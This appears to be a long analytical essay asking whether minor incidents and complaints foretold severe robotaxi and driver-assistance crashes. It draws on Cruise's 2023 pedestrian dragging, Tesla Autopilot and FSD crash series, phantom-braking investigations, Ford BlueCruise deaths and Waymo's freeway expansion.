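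They were talking about anticipating the Nissan's collision, not about the dragging. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, took a similar view of the crash as a whole. The Autopian's *Internal Report Shows Cruise Didn't Think Its Robotaxi Dragging A Pedestrian Was* (2024) quotes the report's account of a leadership meeting. The safety and engineering teams asked whether to ground the fleet while they made a quick fix to help the cars detect people underneath the vehicle or outside its immediate surroundings. Vogt and the chief operating officer refused, and Vogt called the crash an "edge case."

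Koopman argues in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that a robotaxi has to respond sensibly to accidents that other people start, because such accidents are bound to happen. The woman could have ended up in front of the robotaxi without being thrown over a Nissan, for example if she had seen the Nissan coming and run back toward the sidewalk. The software had detected that she was standing in traffic with a car heading for her, and Koopman thinks this alone should have counted as a warning. In his view, developers shouldn't let their sense of what is reasonable override a methodical safety analysis.

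The staff are right that the sequence of events before the impact was very unusual, and few human drivers would have predicted it. But their argument doesn't apply to the dragging, which required no second car. Cruise's recall report describes the danger as a collision with a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground" in the car's path, and people trip, fall off bicycles and lie down in roads. People at Cruise also didn't need a crash to learn that a car shouldn't drive off with a person under it. Luu's notes include a remark from the company's October 3 meeting with NHTSA that moving is the last thing you would want to do in that situation. The participants disagree about who said this, but apparently nobody disputed the point.

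The danger was foreseeable, but earlier minor events may not have revealed it. If Koopman is right, a careful analysis would have made this a known hazardous scenario under ISO 21448 before any Cruise car had hit anyone. That would be a reason to rely less on the record of minor events.

Cruise's earlier problems may even have made the dragging more likely. Before the crash, its cars had blocked streets and obstructed emergency crews, which caused friction with city officials. Koopman suspects that this criticism encouraged a design that cleared the lane quickly instead of waiting for help. He offers no documents to prove it, but the incentive is plausible because the company had received repeated complaints about cars that stayed put and, as far as we know, none about cars that moved when they shouldn't have. Uber had similarly delayed emergency braking because it was worried about false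 alarms.

### Why minor events rarely test what happens after a crash

Near-misses can show a great deal about how a car detects people and predicts their movements, but nothing about how it behaves after hitting someone, because the software for that never runs. Of the 1,113 pedestrian conflicts in NHTSA's file, 1,108 ended without contact. Cruise could not have learned from those 1,108, however closely it studied them, whether its cars would mistake a frontal impact for a side one.

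Most actual collisions are poor tests too. If another driver clips a robotaxi's rear corner, pulling over is usually the right response, and the robotaxi might do so even if its software misidentified which side was hit. An observer would see nothing wrong. The company could find these hidden errors by comparing the software's record of each collision with what actually happened. Even minor collisions would then test the software, but someone would have to examine crashes that seemed to have gone well.

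Human test drivers make the problem even harder to detect. A driver who felt an impact would presumably brake and keep the car stopped, so years of supervised testing could pass without the software ever responding to an impact on its own. Koopman believes a safety driver in the car on October 2 would have prevented the dragging.

The harm also depends less on luck than it did with the misplaced pole. When a car misjudges an impact with a person who is now under its bumper, the presence of someone vulnerable is part of what triggers the error. This resembles cause B in the earlier arithmetic, which is very rare but severe in a large share of cases. Better driving makes such failures rarer still, which leaves fewer chances to discover the fault. A former industry executive made a similar point to Luu, saying that people who handle emergencies get good at it through a steady stream of small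 ones.

### Have later robotaxi collisions tested it?

Robotaxis have had many collisions since 2023, but the typical one provides little evidence about whether the software can find a person it can no longer see. Waymo reported to NHTSA that in December 2025, a truck turning right from the left lane in Brisbane, California, made contact with a Waymo car that had already stopped, touching it with its trailer. A May 2026 report to NHTSA describes a similar collision in Los Angeles, where a passing car touched a stationary Waymo on a narrow street. Nobody was in front of or underneath either Waymo, so the software did not need this ability.

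A more relevant case is a Waymo car's collision with a nine-year-old child in a school zone, which the NTSB began investigating in 2026. The car had to respond after hitting a person, as Cruise's did. However, IIHS, a research institute funded by insurers, reports that the child's injuries were minor. This suggests that the child did not end up beneath the car, the situation in which Cruise's software failed. To use the crash as a test, investigators would need to compare the software's estimate of the child's position after the impact with the video, and establish whether the car waited for a human before moving.

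Developers can run a better test without waiting for an injury by putting a dummy under the bumper on a closed course, or by replaying the San Francisco crash in simulation and varying the person's position, the lidar's view and the map one at a time. Cruise installed its repair on its supervised test cars but had shut down by the time NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025. NHTSA based that decision on a recall for behavior after a collision, and it did not publish an answer to its original question about whether the cars were cautious enough around pedestrians.

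## Do the same severe crashes happen again?

The Tempe death and the San Francisco dragging each happened once. Other severe crashes have closely resembled earlier ones, sometimes years later, and these repeats are the strongest evidence against the novelty thesis. If the worst failures came from a great many unrecorded triggers and errors, two of them should rarely match. The best-documented repeats involve Tesla's driver-assistance systems, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD).

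People use repeated crashes to support three different claims. The weakest is that the later crash was not new, and this is the only one that a second crash proves. A stronger claim is that the first crash was not new either, because the same error had already happened harmlessly, whether or not anybody noticed. The strongest is that minor events gave warning of the first crash, which requires somebody to have recorded a harmless version beforehand.

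| Series | Shared trigger | Apparent shared error | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing trailers | A truck trailer crossing a highway | Not stopping for the trailer | May 2016, March 2019, July 2023 |
| Emergency scenes | A stationary emergency or road-maintenance vehicle on a highway | Driving on until just before impact | 16 crashes, January 2018 to January 2022 |
| Mountain View | A left exit ramp splitting from a highway | Steering out of the lane toward the barrier | Several earlier trips, then March 2018 |
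| Reduced visibility | Sun glare, fog or airborne dust | Not noticing that the cameras could no longer see well | Nine crashes, including a death in November 2023 |

### Trailers across the road

On May 7, 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot was traveling at 74 mph near Williston, Florida, when a truck turned left across its lanes. The car went under the trailer, which sheared off its roof, and the driver died. The weather was clear and the sun was behind the car. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) found no record that the car had identified the truck as either a moving hazard or a stationary object. The collision warning never sounded, and neither the car nor the driver braked.

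Nearly three years later, on March 1, 2019, a Model 3 went under a crossing trailer at 69 mph in Delray Beach, Florida, and its driver also died. NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* gives nearly the same probable cause as for Williston: the truck driver failed to yield, and the car's driver didn't react because of relying too heavily on the automation. The summary doesn't cover what the software detected, so the claim that the software made the same error in both crashes is an inference from the outcome.

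A third fatal crash followed in July 2023 in Warrenton, Virginia, where a Model Y struck the side of a tractor-trailer turning across a rural highway. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) concludes that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to avoid it. Tesla had begun switching from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, so this car probably had different sensors from the first two. A single faulty piece of software is therefore unlikely to explain all three crashes.

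After the Williston crash, Tesla updated Autopilot in September 2016 to warn drivers sooner when their hands were off the wheel. After three warnings, the steering feature would switch off for an hour or until the driver restarted the car. The Williston driver had set off seven visual warnings in 41 minutes, so this lockout might have saved him. In the Delray Beach crash, investigators found no evidence of the driver's hands on the wheel in the last eight seconds, or about 800 feet at 69 mph (Shepardson, 2020, *Safety Probe Finds Tesla Driver Killed in Crash Reported Prior Autopilot Problems*). The updated system still allowed at least two minutes of hands-off driving at that speed before its first warning, which is too long to catch such a lapse.

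The evidence about what came before Williston is poor. NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), which closed the agency's investigation, lists no complaints for the 43,781 cars it covered. But it also lists no crashes or deaths, even though a fatal crash had prompted the investigation. The lack of listed complaints is therefore weak evidence that no earlier drivers had noticed the problem.

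### Stopped emergency vehicles

In August 2021, NHTSA opened an investigation, PE21020, into Teslas that had hit vehicles at emergency scenes. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2021) lists 11 such crashes since January 2018, with 17 injuries and one death. Most happened after dark, at scenes with warnings such as flashing lights, flares, cones or an illuminated arrow.

Koopman and Widen cited this investigation as ending in a recall without a specific, reproducible defect. When NHTSA upgraded the investigation in June 2022, it dropped one crash, in which the parked vehicle had been out of traffic with its lights off, and added six others. After the first of the 16 crashes, in Culver City, California, nearly 23 months passed before the next, but the other 15 happened within about 25 months. Growth in the number of Teslas may partly explain why the crashes became more frequent.

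The drivers had time to react. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022), the scene would have been visible for an average of eight seconds in the crashes with video. In the 11 crashes with detailed data, all the drivers had their hands on the wheel, but none took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than a second before impact.

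The software errors may have varied more than the drivers' behavior did. In most of the crashes, collision warnings activated just before impact, and in about half, automatic emergency braking intervened. Those cars had detected something, though too late, while the Williston car apparently detected nothing.

Tesla tried to repair the software with updates intended to improve the detection of emergency lights in low light. NHTSA was asking about these updates by October 2021. Another of the 16 crashes happened in Desert Center, California, in January 2022. NHTSA does not say whether that car had the updates or whether the vehicle it hit had its lights on, so the crash doesn't prove that the repair failed.

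Half of the 14 crashes in NHTSA's main 2022 tally caused no injuries. These count as minor events, so one of them may have been an earlier, harmless version of the fatal crash. But the tally doesn't show which crashes caused the injuries, so it can't establish whether a harmless one came first. It also lists no complaints, and there is no published near-miss from before Culver City.

### The exit ramp at Mountain View

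On March 23, 2018, Walter Huang was using Autopilot in a Model X on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California. The car steered left into the gore, the paved wedge between a highway and an exit ramp, and hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph. Huang died. The NTSB attributed the steering to "system limitations." It attributed Huang's lack of response to overreliance on Autopilot and distraction, probably from a phone game.

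Autopilot had made this mistake before. Shepardson reports that, according to data from the car, Autopilot had steered toward the same area on earlier trips and Huang had corrected it. BGR, quoting Bloomberg's account of NTSB documents, dates one of these events to four days before the crash, at the same location, and another to several weeks earlier. Huang had told his wife and brother about the problem. According to the family's attorney, quoted by KQED, he had also discussed with a friend how a software patch had made the car veer. The attorney was not a neutral witness, but the car's data support the claim that it had veered before.

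This is the closest match to the continuity thesis in the four series. The trigger and the error were both on record and had occurred together at the same place. The main difference on March 23 was that Huang did not correct the steering. The highway patrol had failed to report damage to the crash cushion in front of the barrier after an earlier collision. The damaged cushion made Huang's injuries worse but did not contribute to the steering error.

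Investigators found the earlier events only after Huang's death, but hindsight is unlikely to explain their similarity to the crash, because the same car made the same mistake at the same exit. Still, the earlier events were of limited use as a warning. The car had stored the evidence and Huang's family knew about the problem, but none of these accounts shows that a Tesla engineer examined the events before the crash.

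If a patch did cause the veering, other Teslas with the same software may have veered at that exit too. Tesla could have looked for a cluster of steering corrections there. A cluster would have shown that the error was dangerous, but not which driver would fail to correct it.

### Glare, fog and dust

NHTSA opened another investigation in October 2024, after four FSD crashes in reduced visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian. By March 18, 2026, the agency had identified nine crashes. It then closed the preliminary phase, PE24031, and upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering about 3.2 million vehicles.

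Ordinary conditions triggered these crashes, so rarity does not explain them. In its latest letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA calls glare, fog and airborne dust "relatively common." The letter also quotes a Tesla post on X saying that the fleet's mileage allowed FSD to react safely to any strange scenario, "no matter how rare."

FSD includes software that is supposed to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, this software either didn't detect the problem or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

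The fatal crash happened on November 28, 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on June 27, 2024, and began developing an update to the detection software the next day. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Under the repair rule, this could mean that the nine crashes involved more than one kind of failure, or that the repair was incomplete. In its notice opening EA26002, NHTSA raises concerns about the software both before and after the update, which favors the second explanation.

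NHTSA's two notices give a date only for the fatal crash. Of the other eight crashes, one caused an injury and seven caused none. Some of those seven may have preceded the fatal crash, but the notices don't establish the order. Tesla also told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labeling had prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently, which the agency believes may have led to underreporting.

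The investigation appears to still be open as of early December 2026, with no published recall, closure or reply from Tesla. Electrek (2026) describes an engineering analysis as the last step before NHTSA either closes a case or pushes for a recall. In a letter of July 2, NHTSA gave Tesla until August 12 to answer. The agency asked for everything related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us," and for the reasons for a 2024 change that turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It also asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would let it calculate crash rates. NHTSA is examining six more incidents that may belong to the series.

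### How surprising is a repeat?

Suppose investigators have 30 severe crashes, which makes 435 pairs. If there were 100,000 equally common kinds of severe crash, as in the second of Koopman's imaginary worlds, they should expect about 0.004 matching pairs (435/100,000). With 100 kinds, they should expect about four. Even one genuine match would therefore be strong evidence against severe crashes coming from 100,000 equally rare causes.

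Finding that some severe crashes repeat would not rule out a mixture of common and rare causes. If a few common causes produced half of the severe crashes and 100,000 rare ones produced the other half, the first half would contain many repeats and the second almost none. Investigators also group crashes into series because they look alike, which leaves out any severe crash that has no copy. Famous series therefore can't be used to estimate what share of all severe crashes are repeats. That would require a complete set, such as the 956 Autopilot crashes that NHTSA later sorted.

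The result also depends on whether we count crashes or kinds of failure. If each series is one kind of failure, 25 of the 29 crashes in the four series followed an earlier crash of the same kind, so new failures look rare when we count crashes. Counting kinds leaves the question open, because there are only four, and only the Mountain View steering error has a documented harmless event before its first severe crash.

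Two crashes with similar outcomes aren't necessarily the same failure. In October 2026, a Tesla killed a 71-year-old man who was crossing Interstate 80 on foot in Vallejo, California, and its driver said FSD was on. Barmann (2026), in *Elderly Man Killed By Tesla In Self-Driving Mode on I-80 In Vallejo*, also mentions the 2023 death of a pedestrian on an Arizona freeway. But the Vallejo crash happened at about 2:35 a.m., the Tesla's dash camera video showed the car braking and steering away, and Barmann mentions no fog or dust, so the crash doesn't clearly belong with the reduced-visibility crashes.

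Other crashes may also be repeats, but redactions make it impossible to tell. In *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, Popa (2026) describes two deaths involving Teslas that were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. The cases sound alike, but Tesla redacted the reasons the cars had stopped. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) also question how much the public can learn from redacted federal records.

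### Did a harmless version come first?

The first severe crash in a series was probably not the first occurrence of the error behind it, even if no earlier occurrence was recorded. Suppose each occurrence has the same independent chance *s* of ending in a severe crash. The chance that at least one harmless occurrence came before the first severe crash is then 1 − *s*, because the very first occurrence is severe with probability *s*. If one occurrence in 100 is severe, this chance is 99%, and on average 99 harmless occurrences come first.

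Harmless occurrences are only useful as warnings if someone records them. If a share *q* of them enter the record, the chance that the first severe crash has no recorded forerunner is

*s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*q*).

| Share of harmless occurrences recorded (*q*) | Chance of no recorded forerunner when *s* is 1% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 91% |

With driver assistance, both *s* and *q* are probably low, because drivers catch most errors and rarely report them. If a driver brakes in time to avoid hitting a fire truck, for example, the error won't appear in crash reports. Crashes can be missed too. NHTSA found that the crash data Tesla received automatically came mostly from crashes in which air bags or similar devices had fired, and air bags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to police.

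Careful drivers can also prevent the error from showing. If a driver sees a trailer crossing ahead and brakes early, the car's data might show an ordinary takeover even if Autopilot would have driven into the trailer. The Mountain View error was easier to recognize afterward because Huang corrected the steering only after the car had begun to veer.

### Why errors repeat

Human drivers make mistakes individually, but hundreds of thousands of cars can run the same software, so a trigger that causes an error in one car will probably cause the same error in others. An update can also give every car a new error at once. Waymo's cars have repeatedly entered closed lanes, which suggests that robotaxis share errors too.

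Some errors come from a limit in the sensors. If glare washes out part of a camera's image, better training can't recover the lost details, though the software could still learn to slow down or warn the driver sooner. Tesla disputes that glare is a lasting limit. In April 2025, it said that direct photon counting, which works from the camera's raw light measurements, eliminated the problem. A year later, NHTSA still didn't know which cars had the update. Adding radar would not necessarily solve everything, since Tesla was still using both radar and cameras at the time of the Williston crash.

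Other errors repeat because nobody makes the relevant repair. According to the owner's manual for the Williston car, Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was only for highways with entry and exit ramps. But the software allowed its use at up to 90 mph on the road where the driver died, which trucks could cross. In its 2017 report, NTSB identified where Autopilot could be used as a safety issue and made recommendations to Tesla and other manufacturers. After the Delray Beach crash, NTSB found that a contributing cause was still Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for. Blocking Autopilot on roads with cross traffic would have removed the trigger even if the software never learned to recognize a trailer.

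Tesla recalled Autopilot in December 2023, more than seven and a half years after the Williston crash and nearly six years after the Culver City crash. The recall addressed the controls meant to keep drivers attentive, which Tesla conceded might be insufficient in some circumstances.

Human supervision can allow an error to persist. While drivers catch nearly every occurrence, the company sees few crashes and has less reason to look for the cause. If drivers then become less attentive, the same error causes more crashes even if it is no more common. Topka (2025), NHTSA's head of defect investigations, questioned Tesla about a statement that an update would "reduce the need for driver attention." Unless such an update also reduces the software's errors, it could turn familiar near-misses into crashes.

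### Slow correction or predictable failure?

Someone who thinks the worst failures are new could accept all of these repeats and still argue that they show companies were slow to fix faults, not that the crashes were predictable. Suppose a fault causes one severe crash per 100 million miles and the fleet drives 50 million miles a month. If the company fixes the fault a month after the first crash, we should expect an average of 0.5 repeats. If it takes 34 months, the gap between the Williston and Delray Beach crashes, we should expect 17, even though the first crash was equally new in both cases.

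This reply is correct about the number of repeats. Equally, a lack of repeats doesn't make a failure unpredictable. For example, Cruise's driverless cars stopped operating soon after the San Francisco dragging, so they had little chance to repeat it.

But repeats do show that a fault occurs often enough to cause several severe crashes. If the fault is usually harmless, it must also have occurred many times without harm, probably including some times before the first crash. The defender can deny this only by arguing that the fault causes a severe crash nearly every time it occurs. That is plausible when a car is heading toward a trailer at 70 mph with an inattentive driver, but much less plausible when the driver is watching.

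Whether anyone could have predicted the first trailer crash therefore depends on what happened when attentive drivers met crossing trucks. The Williston car's memory card could normally keep data for the car's whole life, including the driver's braking and the distance to any vehicle ahead. Tesla gave the NTSB data covering the 42 hours before the crash. Someone with older data from the whole fleet could have searched it for cases where drivers braked hard at highway crossings while Autopilot registered nothing ahead.

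## Did complaints of phantom braking foretell serious crashes?

Drivers rarely report an error they catch in time, but Tesla owners have complained in large numbers about phantom braking, because a car that slows sharply on an open highway frightens the people in it. This makes phantom braking a good test of the accident pyramid, which implies that so many complaints should have come with some serious crashes.

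The complaints could have been a warning in two ways. Phantom braking might itself cause a serious crash if the driver behind can't stop in time. It might also be a sign of generally poor perception, since software that reports hazards where there are none might miss real ones too.

### Four years of complaints about Teslas

NHTSA opened an investigation, PE22002, on February 16, 2022. In the previous nine months, it had received 354 complaints about Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022, none of them involving a crash (NHTSA, 2022). Owners described rapid braking at highway speed, without warning and often several times in one drive.

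NHTSA closed the case on June 29, 2026, without requiring Tesla to do anything. The investigation then covered about 695,000 cars. NHTSA's *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) lists 1,182 complaints, and Tesla had 25,731 reports in its own files. After removing duplicates, NHTSA (2026) counted 25,900 incidents, none involving a crash, injury or death.

The car typically lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds, often on a sunny road with shadows across it. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. NHTSA concluded that the gap to the vehicle behind had not shrunk enough to cause a collision, and it cited a "low demonstrated hazard to drivers." It added that closing the case was not a finding that no defect existed.

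These figures are very far from Heinrich's ratio. If each incident counted as one of his accidents without injury, 25,900 incidents would imply about 2,500 minor injuries and 86 major ones. By the rule of three, the chance that a reported incident ends in a crash would be below about 1 in 8,600 if the reports were independent and the list of crashes complete, but neither is certain. NHTSA counted only 3,547 distinct cars, so many reports probably came from the same cars. If a driver runs into the back of a Tesla that braked for nothing, the police may blame that driver, and the crash may never be linked to phantom braking.

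### The Bay Bridge pile-up

The count does not include one well-known crash. On November 24, 2022, a Tesla on San Francisco's Bay Bridge moved into the far left lane and braked from about 55 to about 20 mph, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla In Full-Self Driving Mode Caused 8 Car Pile-Up On Bay Bridge* (2022). Eight vehicles crashed. According to an incident report obtained by The Intercept (2023), a two-year-old had a scrape and a bruise.

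Claims Journal reported that the driver told police FSD had malfunctioned. Federal data later confirmed that FSD was on, according to Notebookcheck's *Government investigation finds Tesla FSD was indeed engaged during the Bay Bridge*, but this doesn't establish why the car braked. The car was a Model S, and PE22002 covered only the Model 3 and Model Y, so NHTSA's count of zero applies only to those two models.

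If the slowdown before the pile-up was phantom braking, the error was familiar but the slowdown was much larger than usual. Suppose a driver is following one second behind at 55 mph, a gap of about 25 meters, and doesn't react. If the car ahead loses 15 mph over two seconds, the driver hits it after 4.7 seconds at a relative speed of 15 mph. If it loses 35 mph over three seconds, the driver hits it after about 3.1 seconds at a relative speed of 35 mph. The pile-up is a plausible example of a recorded minor error happening in worse circumstances, but the known injuries were minor, so it provides little evidence about the worst failures.

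### False braking in other vehicles

Other companies' vehicles have had similar problems, with very different numbers of crashes:

| Investigation | Vehicles covered | Incidents on file | Crashes | Crashes per 1,000 incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla phantom braking | 695,000 | 25,900 | 0 | 0 |
| Honda Accord and CR-V emergency braking | About 3 million | 2,876 | 47 | 16 |
| Honda Insight and Passport emergency braking | 295,000 | 475 | 3 | 6 |
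| Cruise hard braking | 1,194 | 7,632 | 10 | 1.3 |

NHTSA opened its main Honda investigation five days after PE22002. NHTSA (2022) initially had 278 complaints, including reports of six crashes. By April 2024, Carrier Management (2024) reported 47 crashes and 93 incidents with injuries. NHTSA had received 1,294 complaints directly, or about 0.4 per 1,000 cars. The Teslas had about four times that complaint rate, at 1.7 per 1,000, but no crashes on file.

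The likely explanation is that owners were describing different kinds of braking. The Honda investigation concerned automatic emergency braking, which is designed to brake hard just before a collision. PE22002, the Tesla investigation, excluded emergency braking and covered milder slowdowns under cruise control and driver assistance. Honda suggested that some customers misunderstood the system. In the smaller investigation of the Insight and Passport, NHTSA (2025) noted that many owners said dealers couldn't reproduce the problem or had called it normal.

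Cruise's robotaxis are a better test of how false braking affects people behind the car. Of the ten crashes that NHTSA (2024) linked to hard braking, four injured a vulnerable road user. NHTSA selected 7,632 braking events by measures such as deceleration, so they include justified braking, and the crash rate for false braking alone could be higher. Cruise told NHTSA that its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers.

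In its recall, Cruise explained that a car might brake unexpectedly because it mispredicted the path of someone following closely, or because its sensors were less precise at such short range. The person following could therefore both trigger the braking and be the most likely to get hurt. The average danger across all hard braking would understate the danger in these cases.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled 258 vehicles after unexpected braking led to two rear-end collisions that injured motorcyclists, according to Claims Journal (2025). These crashes fit the continuity thesis fairly well, because hard braking that is usually harmless can injure a motorcyclist close behind. But NHTSA's file on Cruise's hard braking records no deaths, and phantom braking in general looks more like the common, mild cause in the earlier mixture arithmetic than the rare, dangerous one.

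### Scrapes in the parking lot

Tesla's Actually Smart Summon feature lets an owner use a phone to call the car across a parking lot. NHTSA investigated it from January 2025 to April 2026 and found 159 incidents, including 97 crashes, among about 2.6 million cars with the feature. NHTSA (2026) reported no injuries, and no damage serious enough to deploy an air bag or require a tow. A fraction of 1% of the millions of sessions led to an incident.

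Heinrich's ratio predicts about nine minor injuries for 97 crashes without injury. But the cars were moving slowly and mostly hit parking gates, parked cars and short bollards, so the lack of injuries is unsurprising. It doesn't show that the same errors would be harmless on a street.

In two of the summoning crashes, snow partly or fully covered the forward cameras, the software didn't notice, and the car hit an empty parked car. FSD had made a similar error in the more serious glare, fog and dust crashes. It isn't known whether one repair would have prevented both kinds of failure. Even if it would have, the snow crashes probably came too late to be a warning, since the one fatal crash in the glare, fog and dust series was in November 2023, more than a year before NHTSA opened the summoning case. Tesla released its first update to detect blocked cameras nine days after that case opened.

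### Fewer false alarms, more missed hazards

Phantom braking and failing to brake are opposite errors, and reducing one can increase the other. Perception software typically gives each possible hazard a score, and the car brakes if the score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold prevents some false alarms, but it also means the car will not brake for real hazards that score just below it. *Vision Zero* (2019) explains that engineers accept more missed hazards to keep false alarms in emergency braking extremely rare, because a car that brakes hard for no reason might be hit by another car. Uber's action suppression made a similar trade-off by delaying braking.

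Suppose that in every million miles a car passes 100,000 harmless things that might look like hazards, such as shadows and overhead signs, and 1,000 real hazards. The harmless things score 20 on average and the real hazards score 70. Both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10.

| | False alarms per million miles | Missed hazards per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 50 | 135 | 23 |
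| Threshold of 60 | 3 | 159 |
| Threshold of 60, with a better detector that gives real hazards an average score of 80 | 3 | 23 |

Raising the threshold from 50 to 60 removes 98% of the false alarms and would probably reduce complaints by about as much, but it increases missed hazards sevenfold. If drivers catch 999 of every 1,000 missed hazards, crashes from this cause rise from one per 44 million miles to one per 6 million. Someone counting only complaints about phantom braking couldn't distinguish this change from switching to the better detector in the last row, which produces equally few false alarms without the extra misses.

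How likely a hazard must be before the car should brake depends on whether the driver is paying attention. If missing a hazard does 1,000 times as much harm as a false alarm, the car should brake whenever the chance of a real hazard exceeds about 0.1%. If an attentive driver catches 99% of the misses, a miss does only ten times as much harm as a false alarm on average, and the car should brake only if the chance exceeds about 9%. A threshold chosen for attentive drivers will therefore be too high once they stop paying attention.

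The trade-off between false alarms and missed collisions can be much worse in some situations than in others. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) tested a last-resort emergency brake in simulation. When traffic crossed the car's path, the brake gave false alarms in 1.12% of harmless trials and missed 24% of avoidable collisions. When a vehicle ahead braked, the emergency brake missed only 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions, but that test included just 18 harmless trials, too few to measure false alarms well.

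### Has the trade cost lives?

Ford's BlueCruise driver assistance is the clearest real example. According to the NTSB, Ford designed its cruise control not to slow for a vehicle that the sensors had never detected moving if the car was traveling above 65 mph. Ford was worried that the system would mistake signs and overpasses for stopped cars, and that phantom braking would affect surrounding traffic. NHTSA (2025) puts the cutoff at 62 mph.

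In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph, one in San Antonio and the other in Philadelphia. NTSB (2026) reports that three people died and that neither the drivers nor the cars braked. The owner's manual didn't specifically warn that the cruise control would not respond to stationary vehicles at such speeds.

It is less clear that a lower threshold would have saved anyone. The NTSB attributed both crashes mainly to the drivers' failure to respond. In Philadelphia, the car's combined radar and camera system detected the stopped car only 0.4 seconds before impact, and its confidence in the threat was too low to trigger a request for emergency braking. Full braking from that point would have reduced the car's speed of 71 mph by at most about 9 mph. The San Antonio car's BlueCruise module recorded nothing about the crash, so there is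 no way to check what its sensors had detected. Ford's cutoff still removed one possible defense, and it was meant to prevent the phantom braking that owners complain about.

Ford's records also included complaints of too little braking. NHTSA reviewed 2,004 non-crash reports about BlueCruise cars and related Ford models and found a trend of drivers alleging that the cruise control hadn't responded to a stopped or slow vehicle, which often forced them to brake hard. These near-misses closely resemble the fatal crashes. NHTSA doesn't date them, so they may not have preceded the crashes, but they would have been a far more relevant warning than complaints about phantom braking.

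No published evidence shows that Tesla reduced phantom braking by letting its cars miss more hazards. Tesla released updates in February and March 2022 to address the problem, but NHTSA doesn't explain whether the updates raised the threshold for braking or improved detection. FSD did miss vehicles ahead in some of the poor-visibility crashes, but NHTSA doesn't connect those misses with the fall in phantom braking.

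Tesla's switch to cameras alone may have contributed to both phantom braking and serious crashes. NHTSA found that some of the phantom-braking data matched the timing of that change. But removing a sensor can increase both false alarms and missed hazards, so a shared cause wouldn't show that Tesla had traded one for the other.

### What a complaint count measures

The number of complaints is roughly the number of cars, times the miles each drives with the system on, times the errors per mile, times the chance that an owner reports an error. Only the errors per mile measure the software, and any of the other three can change for reasons unrelated to it.

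According to the figures NHTSA gave when it closed its investigation, complaints about the Teslas rose from 99 at the end of 2021 to 314 by mid-February 2022. (The document opening the investigation gives 354.) The number of cars can't have tripled in seven weeks, and NHTSA noted that complaints coincided with a recall, the opening of the investigation and media coverage, so owners had probably become more likely to report the problem. Complaints to NHTSA also made up less than 5% of the incidents eventually on file.

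The later decline is somewhat stronger evidence of improvement. NHTSA counted 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The investigation covered only two model years, so new sales didn't affect the total. But owners could also have become used to the braking, given up complaining or stopped using the system.

Complaints can still reveal that a problem exists, what it feels like to drivers and sometimes when it started. They are much weaker evidence of how often it happens, and a count of false alarms can't measure missed hazards. Owners may not notice a missed hazard in slow traffic. In simulations for *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), the software temporarily lost track of the vehicle ahead. When this lasted more than 0.4 seconds on a highway, 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. Collisions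 were less common in stop-and-go traffic, but the gap shrank to less than a meter in 34.6% of runs, compared with 2.3% normally.

Companies could look for the same pattern in their own logs by counting how often a driver brakes hard for a vehicle that the software hasn't responded to. If they compared the number per mile before and after each update that reduced phantom braking, they would know whether the updated software was also missing more hazards.

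## Do new cities and road types bring failures without precedent?

Comparing a fleet's errors before and after an update is fair only if the cars keep driving on the same kinds of road, and Waymo's haven't. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. According to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*, a filing with California's utilities regulator, the state DMV approved a larger operating domain on November 21. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that a year later Waymo had 13 operating areas, five of them with freeway service. The fleet was also growing. A recall in December 2025 covered 3,067 cars, and one in November 2026 covered 4,488.

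Over those 12 months, Waymo filed five recalls for failures involving school buses, floods, freeway construction zones, closed freeway lanes and officers directing traffic. It had earlier recalled its software over collisions with a utility pole, gates and a towed pickup truck. Only one of the five recalls followed a known collision, so nearly all the events in these filings count as minor. The filings still show when new kinds of failure appeared and sometimes why.

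### More miles, new roads and shared software

A growing fleet encounters rarer triggers even if it stays on the same streets. Waymo put its total at 100 million driverless miles in July 2025, according to Yoshida's *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, and the total was 271 million by September 2026. A trigger that occurs once per 200 million miles would have had a 39% chance of appearing by July 2025 and a 74% chance by September 2026.

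New cities and road types change how often each trigger of a failure occurs. A deep flood might block a car's path once per 200 million miles in a dry city and once per million in a city with frequent flash floods. Some triggers, such as a closed freeway ramp, can't occur until the cars use freeways.

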